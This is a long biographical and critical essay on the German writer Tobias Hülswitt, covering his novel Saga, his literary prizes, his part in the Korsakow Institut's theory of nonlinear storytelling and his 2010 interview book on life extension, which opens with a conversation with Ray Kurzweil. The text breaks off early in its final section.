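# Tobias Hülswitt: a German novelist and his conversations on the future of humans and technology

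## Training in Leipzig and the first novel, Saga

Tobias Hülswitt is a German writer, born in Hanover in 1973. He has published several novels and one children's book, according to *Tobias Hülswitt*, an author profile by Suhrkamp, one of his publishers. His name comes up in debates about technology because of *Werden wir ewig leben? Gespräche über die Zukunft von Mensch und Technologie* (roughly, "Will we live forever? Conversations on the future of humans and technology"), which he and the physicist Roman Brinzanik published in 2010. The book collects fourteen interviews about longer lives and the merging of people with machines. The series began with the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicts that soon artificial intelligence will surpass human intelligence in every field and nobody will have to die a natural death.

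Hülswitt approached the future of humans and technology as a storyteller. In *Tobias Hülswitt*, a short bilingual text that the Villa Aurora artists' residence in Los Angeles printed some time after his stay, he suggests that readers could take the interviews as a collection of stories about people and the fact that they die. He called the genre "real fiction" and added that, in case it did not exist yet, he had thought it up half-asleep in a reading chair Bertolt Brecht had left in the house. By then, he had been interested in real conversation as material for ten years. *Saga*, the novel he published as a student in Leipzig, grew out of remembered events and going over them with a friend.

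He grew up in the southern Palatinate, in south-west Germany, and worked for several years as a stonemason after leaving school. Villa Aurora's profile, *Tobias Hülswitt*, dates the start of his studies in Leipzig to 1997, when he was 23 or 24. He published a book of poems that year, *So ist das Leben* ("Such is life"), which is the earliest dated item in VIAF's library catalogue entry *Hülswitt, Tobias, 1973-*. He spent a year as an editor of the literary magazine *Edit* during his time in Leipzig or soon after it; Villa Aurora does not date the post. He has worked as a freelance writer since 2000, and later returned to the Leipzig institute as a visiting professor.

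### The institute

Students at the Deutsches Literaturinstitut Leipzig take a degree in creative writing. *Götter mit Diplom* ("Gods with a diploma"), an article by the journalist Jan Brandt (2000) for the Berlin weekly *Jungle World*, gives a good picture of the institute in Hülswitt's day. The article is half review and half portrait. Brandt met Hülswitt for coffee in Kreuzberg in the autumn of 2000, when Hülswitt was three years into the course and close to finishing it.

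The course took six semesters and led to a Diplom, the usual German degree at the time, so Brandt could call its graduates certified writers. The institute had about 70 students. More than a hundred people applied each year, and few passed the aptitude test. According to the institute's homepage, applicants had to show literary ability "capable of development". Brandt took this to mean that students must already have talent and that the school teaches them the craft.

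The programme gave theory and practice equal weight. One course dealt with contemporary American literature, and another was called "Der literarische Ausfall", which could mean a literary failure or a literary sortie. Brandt thought such titles might have come from any German or English department, except that the guest lecturers were people like the novelist Marcel Beyer and the publisher's editor Martin Hielscher. Students also had to cover a number of subjects in literary scholarship, so they could not use everything they wrote in their free time as coursework. But Hülswitt did hand in several of the stories in *Saga* as seminar papers.

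So teachers saw parts of the novel before Kiepenheuer & Witsch of Cologne published it. Brandt does not say how much they shaped it. Graf (2007), in *Open Mike*, a master's thesis at the Freie Universität Berlin on a Berlin competition for new writers, lists Hielscher as an editor at Kiepenheuer & Witsch in 1996. This suggests a possible link between the seminar and the book contract, but neither Graf nor Brandt makes that connection, and Hielscher may have had nothing to do with the book.

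Brandt begins his article with a text from the institute headed "Test". It asks the reader to imagine remembering events that he does not remember, to form a short sentence, to sit up straight, and to choose a handkerchief and blow his nose. Brandt connects the first instruction to *Saga*. He writes, a little unkindly, that Hülswitt, at 27, already had trouble remembering his youth, or imagining a different one, and therefore wrote down the stories of his life.

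Graf lists the influence of writing schools among the recurring complaints about the competition she studied. The underlying worry, that too much encouragement produces too many professional authors, is much older. *Literaturpreise* (Dücker and Neumann, 2005), a register of German-language literary prizes, quotes a 1924 Swiss essay in which a writer named Greyerz argued for making the career harder. Greyerz thought that a country needed a few good authors, not a mass of them, and that it was an honourable custom to take up writing only after securing a civil occupation.

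Hülswitt had worked in a trade first, but he took the other side. He told Brandt that writers had once been "gods" to him and that he had been afraid of them. Now he was a writer himself and was around other writers all the time. He thought it was a great relief for everyone that more and more people were writing, and that writing was no longer the privilege of a few intellectuals.

### Saga

Brandt wrote about *Saga* when it had just come out. It is a short book of 150 pages with a first-person narrator, and it begins at a Zen seminar in Belgium. The godo, or master, teaches the participants to let go and not to tense up, and tells them that thoughts are like clouds that drift past. The narrator's thoughts instead collect and start to rain, so heavily that he believes everything he has ever encountered is coming down. The rest of the book consists of these thoughts.

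*Saga* recounts many everyday episodes from a youth spent between Landau, a town in the southern Palatinate, and Leipzig. The narrator comes home drunk and runs into his mother. He has a brother, Franzl, who is not actually his brother. He hitchhikes across Germany with some Irishmen who always overtake on the right, and he meets old friends in pubs but feels no familiarity. He thinks about the people he knew who managed to grow up and those who killed themselves.

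Brandt describes these as stories with no plot, beginning or end, and says the narrative moves in circles. He reads the Zen chapter as instructions for reading the book, in which the master's advice to the participants also tells the reader to give in to the text and stop expecting it to lead somewhere. This reading is clever and generous, since it treats as a method what another critic might have called shapelessness. The opening scene gives it some support, because starting with a scene about being unable to keep one's thoughts in order suggests that Hülswitt was not trying to hide the lack of a plot.

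Brandt also interpreted the novel through its title. "Saga" means something like "what is said", and sagas in that sense rest on oral tradition. Many of the episodes struck him as if Hülswitt had told them to a good friend with a tape recorder running. Hülswitt did go back over every passage with a friend, so that the friend could add his own memories. Hülswitt said the result was "very close" to real events. He replaced the real names with invented ones only shortly before he delivered the manuscript, and when the book was out he hoped that nobody would feel compromised.

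For most of the writing, Hülswitt's characters had the names of real people, and he fictionalized them only at the end, as a precaution. A second person who had been there checked his memories and added to them. Only Hülswitt and his friends could judge how close the book stayed to real events, and Brandt's claim about this comes from Hülswitt.

Hülswitt told Brandt that he wrote the novel to keep the pain of the memories from paralysing him and to defend himself against the suggestion that youth had been the best time of his life. "But it wasn't," he said. At one point the narrator expresses a related wish to live through certain things again, just to understand exactly what happened. Brandt describes him as a young man who wants to preserve the past so that he can finally have things under control.

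These motives are in tension. A person who wants to be free of painful memories has no obvious reason to preserve them, and someone who denies that his youth was happy might be expected to leave it alone. If anything reconciles the motives, it is the idea that a remembered event loses some of its power once it is put into the right words. Brandt noticed this in the prose. He writes that the narrator at times seems unable to hold a clear thought and jumps between subjects. In the scenes that follow, the narrator searches desperately for the right expression, as if accurate naming were the only thing left to hold on to in a world out of joint.

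Brandt also distinguishes the book from *Generation Golf*, Florian Illies's essay from the same year on the Germans who grew up in the 1980s. Illies wrote about the shared experiences of a generation that did not want to grow up. Hülswitt, who belongs to that generation by age, chose to keep to his family, his friends and his immediate surroundings, although books about the generation as a whole were what sold in 2000.

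Brandt never says in the article whether he liked *Saga*, and his tone is dry throughout, from the headline about gods with diplomas to the handkerchief. He is interested in the book's form and takes it seriously. He wrote the article after talking with Hülswitt, so some of what looks like interpretation may be Hülswitt's own account of what he was trying to do. Brandt refers to stories and anecdotes rather than a novel, while Graf lists *Saga* as a "Roman" and Villa Aurora also lists it as a novel. Both descriptions are defensible, because the episodes share one narrator and one period of life but are not linked by cause and effect.

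### Prizes

Hülswitt won his first prize while he was still working on this material. In November 1998, in his second year at Leipzig, he was one of three winners of the Open Mike, a competition for young authors writing in German. The Literaturwerkstatt Berlin, a literature centre now called the Haus für Poesie, has held it since 1993. The centre's director, Thomas Wohlfahrt, said in an interview quoted by Graf that the competition began because young authors were sending in more manuscripts for comment than the staff could handle.

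Graf describes the procedure in the mid-2000s. Editors receive the entries without names and pick the finalists on the text alone. Each finalist then reads in public for fifteen minutes, until an alarm clock rings, and a jury of three authors decides in private. Unlike at the better-known Bachmann competition in Klagenfurt, nobody critiques the texts in front of the audience. In 1998 the jurors were Brigitte Oleschinski, Marlene Streeruwitz and Georg M. Oswald, and the other two winners were Boris Preckwitz and Stephan Groetzner. The year before, 430 people had entered. Leipzig students did well in the competition. Brandt reports that in 2000 they made up five of the 24 finalists, and that one of them, Claudia Klischat, won a prize.

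The win is slightly puzzling because Hülswitt's poems had already come out in 1997. The conditions that Graf quotes exclude anyone with a book of his own, and Haus für Poesie's *About Open Mike* also describes the contest as one for writers under 35 who have not yet published. Either the rule came later or the organisers applied it loosely, since Tim Krohn, one of the winners in 1993, had published a novel in 1990.

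The date of the second prize, the Martha-Saalfeld-Förderpreis, is less certain. The state of Rhineland-Palatinate gives it in memory of an author born in Landau. Graf puts Hülswitt's award in 1998, but Villa Aurora says he won it for *Saga*, which did not appear until 2000. Both could be right if the jury honoured the manuscript. Under the current conditions, set out in Land Rheinland-Pfalz's *Ausschreibung des Martha-Saalfeld-Preises für das Jahr 2024*, the main prize recognises an established body of work, while the Förderpreis helps an author to carry out a project, and the text submitted must be unpublished. If the state had similar rules in 1998, Hülswitt probably won with an early part of *Saga*, though this is a guess. Dücker and Neumann do not list the prize under his name, but they warn that their register is incomplete.

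They do list the third, and Graf gives the same year. In 2003 Hülswitt received the Förderpreis, the award for younger artists that goes with the Kunstpreis Rheinland-Pfalz, the state's arts prize. According to a notice from Land Rheinland-Pfalz, the culture minister, Jürgen Zöllner, presented that year's main prize, worth 10,000 euros, to the Syrian-born novelist Rafik Schami at the state theatre in Mainz.

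Awards of this size are common in Germany. Dücker and Neumann cite a Goethe-Institut count of 1,331 separate literary awards in 2000, so winning three does not prove that a writer is famous. The Open Mike is probably the most significant of the three, because its editors read the texts without knowing who wrote them. Applicants for the Saalfeld award, at least under the present rules, send in a CV and need a tie to Rhineland-Palatinate by birth, residence or subject.

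## Later fiction, teaching and nonlinear storytelling

Hülswitt kept writing fiction after *Saga*, and within the decade he also took part in theorising about how to build stories. His later books for adults include *Ich kann dir eine Wunde schminken* (roughly, "I can paint a wound on you"), *Der kleine Herr Mister* ("Little Mr Mister") and *Dinge bei Licht* ("Things in the light"). VIAF lists the first as a novel and the last as an *Erzählung*, a prose narrative usually shorter than a novel. It gives no genre for *Der kleine Herr Mister*, which Suhrkamp presumably counts among his "several novels".

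*Narrating the Twenty-First Century*, an article on Hülswitt in the journal *German Life and Letters* (Halverson, 2018), dates *Dinge bei Licht* to 2008. That is close in time to his work on stories without a fixed order.

Hülswitt's other books include a children's story and a biography. The children's story, *Benny Bonsai geet sech rächen*, is in Luxembourgish and is about a small elephant who, judging by the title, sets out to take revenge. The biography is of Zoni Weisz, a Dutch Sinto who survived the Nazi genocide, and its subtitle presents Weisz as telling his own life story. If the subtitle is accurate, the book reverses the roles in *Saga*, for which Hülswitt recalled his memories while a friend listened and added to them.

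According to Villa Aurora, Hülswitt also taught at the Berlin University of the Arts and held guest professorships at the Leipzig institute and the Academy of Fine Arts in Munich. Suhrkamp describes the Munich post as a lectureship, and neither source gives dates. The media artist Florian Thalhofer worked at two of the same schools. He lectured in Berlin from 2001 to 2004 and again in 2009/10, and was a guest professor in Leipzig in 2005 and 2006. The two men may have met at either place. At some point they both joined a new organisation in Berlin, the Korsakow Institut für Nonlineare Erzählkultur ("institute for nonlinear narrative culture"), which lists Hülswitt as a founding member who belonged to it for a year and a half.

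### How a Korsakow film works

In nonlinear storytelling, the parts of a story have no fixed order, and the viewer or reader makes the connections between them. Thalhofer wrote a computer program to tell stories this way as part of his diploma project, an interactive film about alcohol called *The Korsakow Syndrome*. According to *Korsakow Software*, a page on his website, he presented the film in Berlin on 6 December 2000, and straight afterwards Willem Velthoven, one of his professors, asked him to help teach a class on interactive narration. Velthoven later had the idea of letting the students use the same program.

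The name Korsakow comes from Sergei Korsakow (1854–1900), a Russian neurologist who described a form of amnesia in alcoholics. Some patients fill the gaps between their memories with invented material, which doctors call confabulation. The Korsakow Institut's *Wer oder was ist Korsakow?* ("Who or what is Korsakow?"), a long text in questions and answers, describes viewers who work out how the pieces of a film belong together as practising "a healthy form of confabulation".

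Thalhofer's material was close to Hülswitt's from the start. In *Codonaut*, an online log of his work, Thalhofer (2019) describes his 1997 *Small World* as 54 little stories about growing up in a small town, Schwandorf in Bavaria. He sees it as the origin of Korsakow. Hülswitt's *Saga* is also a set of episodes on much the same subject, though he had to print them in one order.

The filmmaker Heinz Emigholz named the pieces of such a film "smallest narrative units", or SNUs. A scene in an ordinary film builds on the one before and prepares the next, while an SNU has to make sense mostly by itself. The institute's units last between 30 and 180 seconds, and it recommends similar lengths for written texts. The storytelling inside a unit can be quite conventional. The institute says it does not do Dada, and it leaves syntax and words intact.

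The author then gives each unit two sets of keywords, one describing the unit and the other describing what may come after it. When a unit plays, the program looks for units whose descriptions match the second set and offers them to the viewer. The author can also use keywords to forbid or force certain connections.

No plot holds the units together, so the institute relies on a shared question and a consistent style of camera work, editing and images. In one film, Thalhofer asks why so many Germans left their flags up after the 2006 World Cup, and in another he asks how the 1,600 residents of a housing complex in Bremen are doing.

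A small invented film about people leaving a town shows the mechanism. It has five units:

| Unit | What the viewer sees | Keyword describing it | Keywords for what may follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Station | A woman waits for the last train | train | postcard, house |
| Postcard | A man reads out a card from his brother in Canada | postcard | train, pub |
| House | An estate agent walks through empty rooms | house | postcard, garden |
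| Pub | The landlord lists regulars who no longer come | pub | house, train |
| Garden | A neighbour waters somebody else's tomatoes | garden | pub |

Suppose the film always opens at the station and plays each unit only once. After the station, the program offers the postcard and the house. One person at a computer clicks on one of them. In a cinema or theatre, the audience can vote with laser pointers, and the unit with the most dots plays next. If the house wins, the next choice is between the postcard and the garden. If the audience then picks the garden, it leads to the pub. The pub's keywords point back to the house and the station, which have both played, so the film stops without anyone having seen the postcard. The program then offers "Quit" or "Play", and "Play" starts the film again.

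The route a viewer takes through the units affects what the units seem to mean, and viewers may make connections that the author did not film. A viewer who comes to the pub from the postcard may take the brother in Canada for one of the missing regulars. One who comes from the garden has not heard of the brother and may think of whoever planted the tomatoes.

The method also works outside film. In 2013 Thalhofer cut his recent talks into small pieces for a lecture in Frankfurt and let the audience vote on what to hear. He had tried this twice before, in Montreal and Athens in 2010, and found it fun but "technically a bit tricky".

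### The case against plot

The institute offers filmmakers a technique, but it also thinks that ordinary stories are bad for people. It mainly opposes Aristotle, who wrote in the *Poetics* that a good story has one complete action with a beginning, a middle and an end, and is therefore unified like a living being. The institute believes he was wrong about both stories and living beings. It recommends the *Poetics* to its readers, but with a new subtitle, "How to spread panic damn successfully".

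The argument about panic is that people understand their own lives through the kind of stories they tell. If those stories have conflict, development and resolution, people will expect the same of themselves and try to arrange the future so that it rounds off the past. Real lives contain gaps and accidents, which cause panic when people compare their lives with the neat version. A lack of development causes guilt. People may even look for conflicts because a life without any would make a poor story.

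Someone who thinks of life as a loose group of episodes, each valid on its own, could relax and live more easily with contradictions, and time would pass more slowly. The institute also defends boredom, calling it a gift of time.

The institute also connects plot with death. It argues that in a plotted story, the dramatic structure gives everything that happens its final meaning, especially the deaths of the characters and, through them, our own. It compares the central idea of such a story to a self that could survive the body, much as a film's message might survive the film. For the full argument, it refers readers to "Das Gartenfest" ("The garden party"), an essay its website files under Hülswitt's name, so he evidently supplied part of the thinking even though the institute's text is unsigned. The text's links to an online bookshop suggest that it dates from December 2008 at the earliest,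 about a year before he published a book of conversations on whether people might live forever.

The institute offers little psychological evidence for this. It cites no study showing that people who read plotted novels are more anxious than others, and it presents the benefits of the alternative as its "hope" and its experience. Many readers find a tidy ending calming. It is more plausible that people shape their lives to fit stories they know, but that does not show that doing so usually harms them.

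The institute raises one serious objection to its own view. If a person is a collection of episodes, none of which is accountable for another, it is hard to see how anyone can take responsibility for what they did last year. The institute answers that nonlinear storytelling replaces the old system with a new one, whose shared design places some obligation on each unit, and that responsibility is useless anyway unless people accept it freely. That answer may be adequate for a film, but it would be little help in holding a person to an earlier commitment, such as repaying a loan.

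For the institute, shuffling the scenes does not make a work nonlinear. It calls *Pulp Fiction* only "pseudo-nonlinear" because viewers can easily put its events back into chronological order and recover a plot. It considers David Lynch's *Mulholland Drive* halfway nonlinear, because the film has no recoverable chronology but does have a psychological logic. Lynch's *Inland Empire* is properly nonlinear, but the institute finds it incoherent because it lacks a consistent design. The institute's model is Todd Haynes's *I'm Not There*, which consists of several clouds of narrative in different styles with only the person of Bob Dylan in common.

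*Saga* would do fairly well on this test. A reader could probably sort many of its episodes by the narrator's age, but they would still not form a plot.

### Does the viewer become freer?

The institute says that the viewer of a Korsakow film has the freedom to make the connections. In the five-unit film, this freedom is smaller than it looks. With the station fixed at the start, the other four units could in principle follow in 24 different orders. The keywords allow only three viewings:

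- station, postcard, pub, house, garden
- station, house, postcard, pub
- station, house, garden, pub

Only the first shows everything, and no viewer makes more than two real choices. The author can change the possible viewings considerably by editing the keywords. Adding "garden" to the postcard's second set of keywords raises the number of possible viewings from three to five. If the author instead deletes "garden" from the house's keywords, the tomatoes never appear, however viewers vote.

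The viewer also cannot see any of this. In a footnote, the institute quotes a description of keywords as the authors' "hidden control mechanisms", which can sort, judge or steer without the user knowing the criteria. The reader of a printed novel is better off in one respect, because she can open it at any page. The institute replies that a book always keeps the authority of its original, "correct" order, whereas a Korsakow film has no correct order. This is true, but an author can still make some routes much easier to reach than others.

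Voting complicates the claim further. A person alone at a computer decides what comes next and when to leave, but in a theatre everyone sees the film the majority chose, so someone who wanted the postcard is no freer than at an ordinary screening.

The institute concedes much of this. "Without an author, no story," it writes, and it says the author still chooses the theme, makes the units, sets the style and defines the possible links. It also accepts that people who watch ordinary films already assemble the meaning in their heads. It claims the difference is that a Korsakow viewer does part of this work physically, by clicking, which is a more modest and more convincing claim than the talk of freedom suggests.

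The author can foresee less in a larger film. Three viewings of a five-unit film are easy to check, but nobody could check all the routes through a film with a hundred units and generous keywords. *Korsakow Software* describes the author's position as "creating the rules, but not pre-thinking the experience". The author keeps control of the material but gives up planning what each viewer will feel at each moment. The institute considers the form unsuited to suspense because suspense depends on such planning.

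Leaving aside the question of consciousness, the institute counts the computer as a kind of third author because the computer selects which units to offer. It compares the layer of keywords to the hidden layer in a simple artificial neural network, as the brain researcher Wolf Singer had explained it. But it adds that human thought is vastly more complex, and suggests that "applied statistics" might be a better name than artificial intelligence. Thalhofer returned to the comparison in 2019 with *Codonaut*, a Korsakow film about AI whose form he and his colleagues called a "Neural Network Narrative".

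The Korsakow Institut later made larger promises for nonlinear works, describing them on its website as "stories without a moral, without an opinion". The invented film gives reason to doubt this. Everyone in it has left, is leaving or has stayed behind, and no one arrives. The author expressed a view of the town by choosing those five units, and that view stays the same in any order.

In 2014 Thalhofer wrote that he had been struggling for some time with whether a Korsakow film is a "story" at all, although he was certain it was a narration. A few days earlier he had given a talk called "Why we should stop telling stories".

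### Theory and fiction

In 2011 Hülswitt published *Handbuch des nonlinearen Erzählens* ("Handbook of nonlinear storytelling"), and Halverson considers how it relates to his other writing. She grants that one could study his books by theme or genre, but she prefers to compare them across media because he began his career when it had become normal for authors to write for print, digital and multimedia formats. Her four examples are the handbook, *Dinge bei Licht*, the essay "Mesokosmos" (2011) and *REVOLUTION* (2014), an interactive video project.

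She asks how far Hülswitt manages to use his narrative theory in his own writing. She also asks whether his ability to write successfully in several genres and media is the key to his exploration of nonlinearity. Both questions reflect an interest in how working in so many forms affects the stories an author tells.

In its text, the institute justifies comparing media in this way by distinguishing narrative nonlinearity, the absence of an overall plot, from technical nonlinearity, where the order itself can change. An interactive video can have both, but a printed story such as *Dinge bei Licht* can have only the first, since one page follows another. Comparing the two media therefore helps to show whether an effect comes from dropping the plot or from letting the viewer choose the order.

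*Saga*, which is not among Halverson's four works, makes it harder to judge how much the theory influenced Hülswitt's fiction. He had written this novel without a plot by 2000, the year Thalhofer presented his program and eleven years before the handbook. At least some of the theory may explain what he was already doing.

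## How a novelist came to interview scientists

Hülswitt first heard of Ray Kurzweil's books in 2006 from a friend, a New York filmmaker, as he recalls in his foreword to *Werden wir ewig leben?*, his book with Brinzanik. The friend was probably Richard Kroehling. Brinzanik and Hülswitt thank Kroehling for pointing them to radical life extension (the lengthening of healthy life by decades or centuries) and for helping to make the first contact.

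From October to December 2007 Hülswitt held a fellowship at Villa Aurora, once the home of the novelist Lion Feuchtwanger. He writes that the chance to interview Kurzweil came up during this stay. He did the interview in Boston on 10 January 2008, using the fellowship money to pay for the trip. According to the acknowledgements, the idea for the book took shape in Los Angeles. In the foreword, however, Hülswitt says he decided to question more experts after seeing Kurzweil, so perhaps he had a subject when he left California but no plan for the book until he had met Kurzweil.

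On 23 February 2008 the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, a national daily, printed an interview called "Werden wir ewig leben, Mister Kurzweil?" ("Will we live forever, Mister Kurzweil?"). *Literaturliste*, a bibliography on the University of Innsbruck's website, lists Kurzweil and Hülswitt as joint authors. The first chapter of the book has almost the same title, so the newspaper probably ran a version of the Boston conversation. That spring Hülswitt gave Roman Brinzanik the interview to read, and Brinzanik joined him.

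### Why Kurzweil interested a storyteller

When he heard about Kurzweil, Hülswitt was already working on the link between storytelling and mortality. He gives his reasoning in the foreword, and it has three steps:

1. The structure of the stories we take in and pass on affects how we feel time passing and how we see our own death.
2. Kurzweil says that people will be able to overcome death.
3. Kurzweil's theories therefore matter to the theory of narrative, as well as to the history of humanity and technology.

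As stated, the last step does not follow, because the first premise is about how stories affect people's idea of death, while Kurzweil's claim is about death itself. Even if he were right, stories might still shape people's sense of time. A new heart drug also postpones death, but few people would expect literary theorists to study it.

One way to repair the argument is to treat Kurzweil's theory as a story. In it, each stage of medical progress keeps people alive until the next, and it has no ending. If the structure of stories affects how people see their own death, this story should affect its listeners too, even if the medicine never works.

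Another way is to add that mortality shapes storytelling, as Hülswitt believed. He told Kurzweil that fear of death, or the melancholy or rage that comes from knowing one must die, was among the strongest driving forces of storytelling. In the book's epigraph, the critic Walter Benjamin writes that the storyteller has borrowed his authority from death. If mortality does shape storytelling, people who did not have to die might tell different stories, or have less reason to tell any. But this repair works only if Kurzweil is right, or at least if people believe him. Death must also be more than one motive among several, and people tell plenty of stories about everyday events.

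The first repair is safer because it does not depend on the forecasts. It is enough to support Hülswitt's claim, which is only that the theories are "interesting" for narrative theory.

### The conversation in Boston

Hülswitt began his conversation with Kurzweil with a joke. In the text he and Brinzanik published, he tells Kurzweil that his questions multiplied exponentially during his research, to about 7,000. He says they would need 70 days at 100 questions a day, but that Kurzweil has all the time in the world because he is going to live as long as he likes. Kurzweil replies that 70 days should be only a small fraction of the time he has left.

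In the joke, Hülswitt uses Kurzweil's idea of exponential growth and accepts his conclusion for the sake of the conversation. He then compliments Kurzweil in the same way, calling him "a very interesting pattern". Kurzweil thanks him and explains that he sees people as patterns much more than matter, since the body replaces much of its material within days. He goes on to talk about carbon, DNA and the brain. Hülswitt asks whether the compliment has offended him, and Kurzweil says it has not.

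Next Hülswitt reads out the end of Ovid's *Metamorphoses* in his own German version. Ovid declares that he has made a work that Jupiter's anger, fire, iron and time cannot destroy. Death has power only over his "shell", he says, and he will live on wherever people read him. Hülswitt asks Kurzweil how that sounds.

Kurzweil takes it as a wish to overcome the transience of life. He says that people have long invented ways for the dead to live on, such as rebirth or heaven, and have persuaded themselves that death is good. In his view, this was sensible while they had no alternative, but now they have one. He does not mention Ovid's own solution, which is to have readers. Hülswitt does not press the point but asks what the alternative is, and Kurzweil sets out his programme for living forever.

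The third literary question draws on *The Anxiety of Influence* (1973), in which the American critic Harold Bloom wrote that every poet begins by rebelling against the necessity of death more strongly than other people do. Hülswitt asks whether Kurzweil's work also began with this rebellion. Kurzweil agrees that fear of death inspires many stories and is a driving force in human psychology. But he denies that he started from the goal of overcoming death, or from any other idea of his that resembles religious prophecy.

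He names two other origins. One was his work as an inventor. He needed to know when to start work on a product, because most inventions fail through bad timing, so he studied trends in computing and used them to plan a reading device for blind people that fits into a mobile phone. In 2002 his team calculated that the parts would be small, powerful and cheap enough by 2006, and by his account they finished on time. The other was type 2 diabetes, which he developed at 35. He says the usual treatment made it worse, that he cured himself with supplements and lifestyle changes, and that he concluded he could do the same with any disease.

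The denial is only half convincing. Planning a product has little to do with dying, but a man who falls ill at 35 and decides he can defeat every disease is close to the rebellion Bloom described. Hülswitt does not point this out and turns to practical matters, such as the 250 pills a day he believes Kurzweil takes. Kurzweil corrects the number to 200 and says tests put his biological age at about 40, although he is nearly 60. "Can one trust such tests?" Hülswitt asks. Kurzweil concedes that this is debatable but thinks the tests are right.

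Hülswitt's preparation shows in the literary questions, which draw out Kurzweil's view of death. The short follow-ups get more specific answers from him. For instance, Kurzweil speaks of mathematical models that predict technology, but brings up the reading device only when asked for a concrete example.

### Brinzanik and the other thirteen conversations

Roman Brinzanik was born in Czechoslovakia in 1969 and studied physics and philosophy in Frankfurt and Berlin, according to Suhrkamp's *Foreign Rights Information* (2010), a catalogue for the Frankfurt Book Fair. When the book came out, he was a computational biologist at the Max Planck Institute for Molecular Genetics in Berlin, where he studied the molecular causes of cancer and obesity. He later also worked on renewable energy. *Roman Brinzanik*, a profile by the Berlin arts centre Haus der Kulturen der Welt (HKW), mentions projects for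 countries such as Brazil, Egypt and Kenya.

Hülswitt credits Brinzanik with the scientific grounding that the research and interviews needed. Hülswitt contributed the first conversation and the plan to continue, and he regarded composing the book as literary work. The two conducted the interviews together unless a chapter notes otherwise, as the Kurzweil chapter does. They thank five people for help with transcription and two for rough translations, so several people contributed to the wording of some of the speakers' German.

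Brinzanik took part because he found Kurzweil's ideas a good provocation, if a little odd, and wanted to explain recent science to general readers and encourage public debate about it. In his part of the foreword he asks what the new findings mean for ethics, society, philosophy, the individual psyche, religion and the arts, but adds that trying to settle such questions in a book of interviews would be presumptuous or naive. He and Hülswitt put longer life at the centre of the book because illness, suffering and death seemed to them the deepest link between the sciences, philosophy, religion and the arts.

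Hülswitt writes that the two often played devil's advocate so that each speaker could state his position as sharply as possible. They withheld their own ethical judgements, partly because those judgements were changing as they went along. It is therefore hard to tell from the book what either man believed, since he may have asked a hostile question only to draw out an answer.

Hülswitt also wanted "inner mirrorings" to enliven the text and reflect how closely the disciplines had become interwoven. Brinzanik describes the plan as a mesh of conversations that refer to one another. The simplest way to create such mirrorings is to ask different people the same question. Suhrkamp's *Will we live forever?*, a page for foreign publishers, quotes an ethicist, an artist and a novelist on whether they would like to live for 400 years. The conversations can also return to a subject from another angle.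 Brinzanik traces the boundary between the natural and the artificial through six of them, from the biologist Peter Gruss to the novelist Hans-Ulrich Treichel.

Read in order, the conversations also move from an inventor's promise to a writer's response. Kurzweil comes first, followed by seven scientists working on subjects from stem cells to artificial intelligence and the brain, and then by an ethicist, a demographer, a philosopher, a Jesuit priest, an artist and a novelist. A reader could still start anywhere, as with the units of nonlinear storytelling.

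Hülswitt lists three gaps in the conversations. All the speakers are men. The conversations touch only briefly on the unfair distribution of medical progress around the world. The authors left out most of the economics "for economic reasons".

### Real fiction

Hülswitt calls the genre of the interview book "real fiction". *Das Versprechen ewigen Lebens*, an essay by Brinzanik and Hülswitt (2010) for the news site Spiegel Online, also uses the term for what scientists do. Brinzanik and Hülswitt had found that scientists were magnificent storytellers, whose story of humankind rests on scientific knowledge and so has the authority of a story that nobody seems to have invented. In both uses, real fiction is storytelling that draws its authority from scientific findings or real conversations.

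The German word for "seems" in that definition is *augenscheinlich*, which can mean either "evidently" or "apparently". The story deserves its authority if it is evidently not invented, but the reader should be careful if it only appears that way.

It is hard to say what separates this from good science journalism. Storytelling does not, because the mass media already use many narrative formats to make their material easy to follow, as Kinnebrock, Bilandzic and Klingler note in *Erzählen und Analysieren*, a study of science reporting. The interview form does not either. *Ein neues Menschenbild?* is a volume of conversations with the brain researcher Wolf Singer, who also appears in Hülswitt and Brinzanik's book. According to the bookseller Schweitzer Online's description, Singer discusses free will and criticises futurists who expect artificial brains within a few years. The volume covers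 similar ground without requiring a new genre. And if the *Frankfurter Allgemeine* did print the Boston conversation, the first chapter of Hülswitt and Brinzanik's book had already served as ordinary journalism.

The term excludes interviews with invented people. In 2016 researchers at a technology assessment institute in Karlsruhe published an interview about ageing with three fictional characters, one of them called Ray de Grey. Bolz, Brändle and colleagues explain in *Hightech statt Gehstock* that they gave the characters more extreme positions than scientists usually hold, to create controversy. Hülswitt and Brinzanik also wanted sharp positions, but they had to get them by questioning real people, who could reject a view attributed to them, as Kurzweil did with Bloom's explanation of his work.

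The word "fiction" in "real fiction" fits forecasts best. Kurzweil defends his picture of the world in twenty or thirty years by saying that he used the same kind of model to decide when to build the reading device. The device was real, and this gives some credibility to his picture of a world that did not yet exist. A good science journalist would mark where the finding ends and the guess begins, and would ask other experts about the guess. Hülswitt and Brinzanik did ask other experts. Real fiction is therefore better understood as a way of reading such conversations, with attention to how scientists tell the human story, than as a separate genre. Hülswitt introduced the term lightly, so he may not have wanted it to be much more than that.

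### Publication and translations

Suhrkamp avoided the term, selling the book abroad as "interdisciplinary non-fiction" and assuring foreign publishers that it was not science fiction. In Germany the book came out in 2010 as a 307-page paperback, number 30 in Suhrkamp's *Edition Unseld* (2008), a series of small-format books. Spiegel Online was the series' partner, which probably explains why the authors' essay appeared there.

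The philosopher Ansgar Beckermann gives a less favourable account of the series. The editor Hans-Joachim Simm, whom Brinzanik and Hülswitt thank for his trust, had invited him to write a book about free will for the series. In 2008 the head of the firm told Beckermann that his text was too comprehensive and systematic for a series meant for essays and polemical debate, and he took the book elsewhere. In *Was Frau Unseld-Berkéwicz nicht mag, das druckt sie nicht* ("What Frau Unseld-Berkéwicz doesn't like, she doesn't print"), he suspected that she disliked his views. If the stated reason was the true one, Brinzanik and Hülswitt's conversations suited the series well, because they made no claim to be systematic.

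By the Frankfurt Book Fair in October 2010, Suhrkamp had sold only the Czech rights. It later sold the Turkish, Hebrew and Arabic rights. Kniha Zlín published the Czech edition, *Budeme žít věčně?* by Hülswitt and Brinzanik (2012), in Eva Hermanová's translation. VIAF lists a Turkish title, *Sonsuza kadar yaşayacak mıyız?*, but no Arabic or Hebrew one, so those two editions may never have appeared. Suhrkamp names no buyer for the English rights, although its publicity quotes the demographer James Vaupel, who was sure that the book would find many readers in the English-speaking world. Vaupel and the other four people whose praise Suhrkamp printed were all among the fourteen interviewed in the book.

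## What the conversations found and where Hülswitt stood

Kurzweil began by telling Hülswitt that the performance of information technology grows exponentially, which makes it predictable. He said ten of his employees gathered data for his forecasting models. As evidence that these models could forecast decades ahead, he cited the reading device for blind people, which the models had helped him time.

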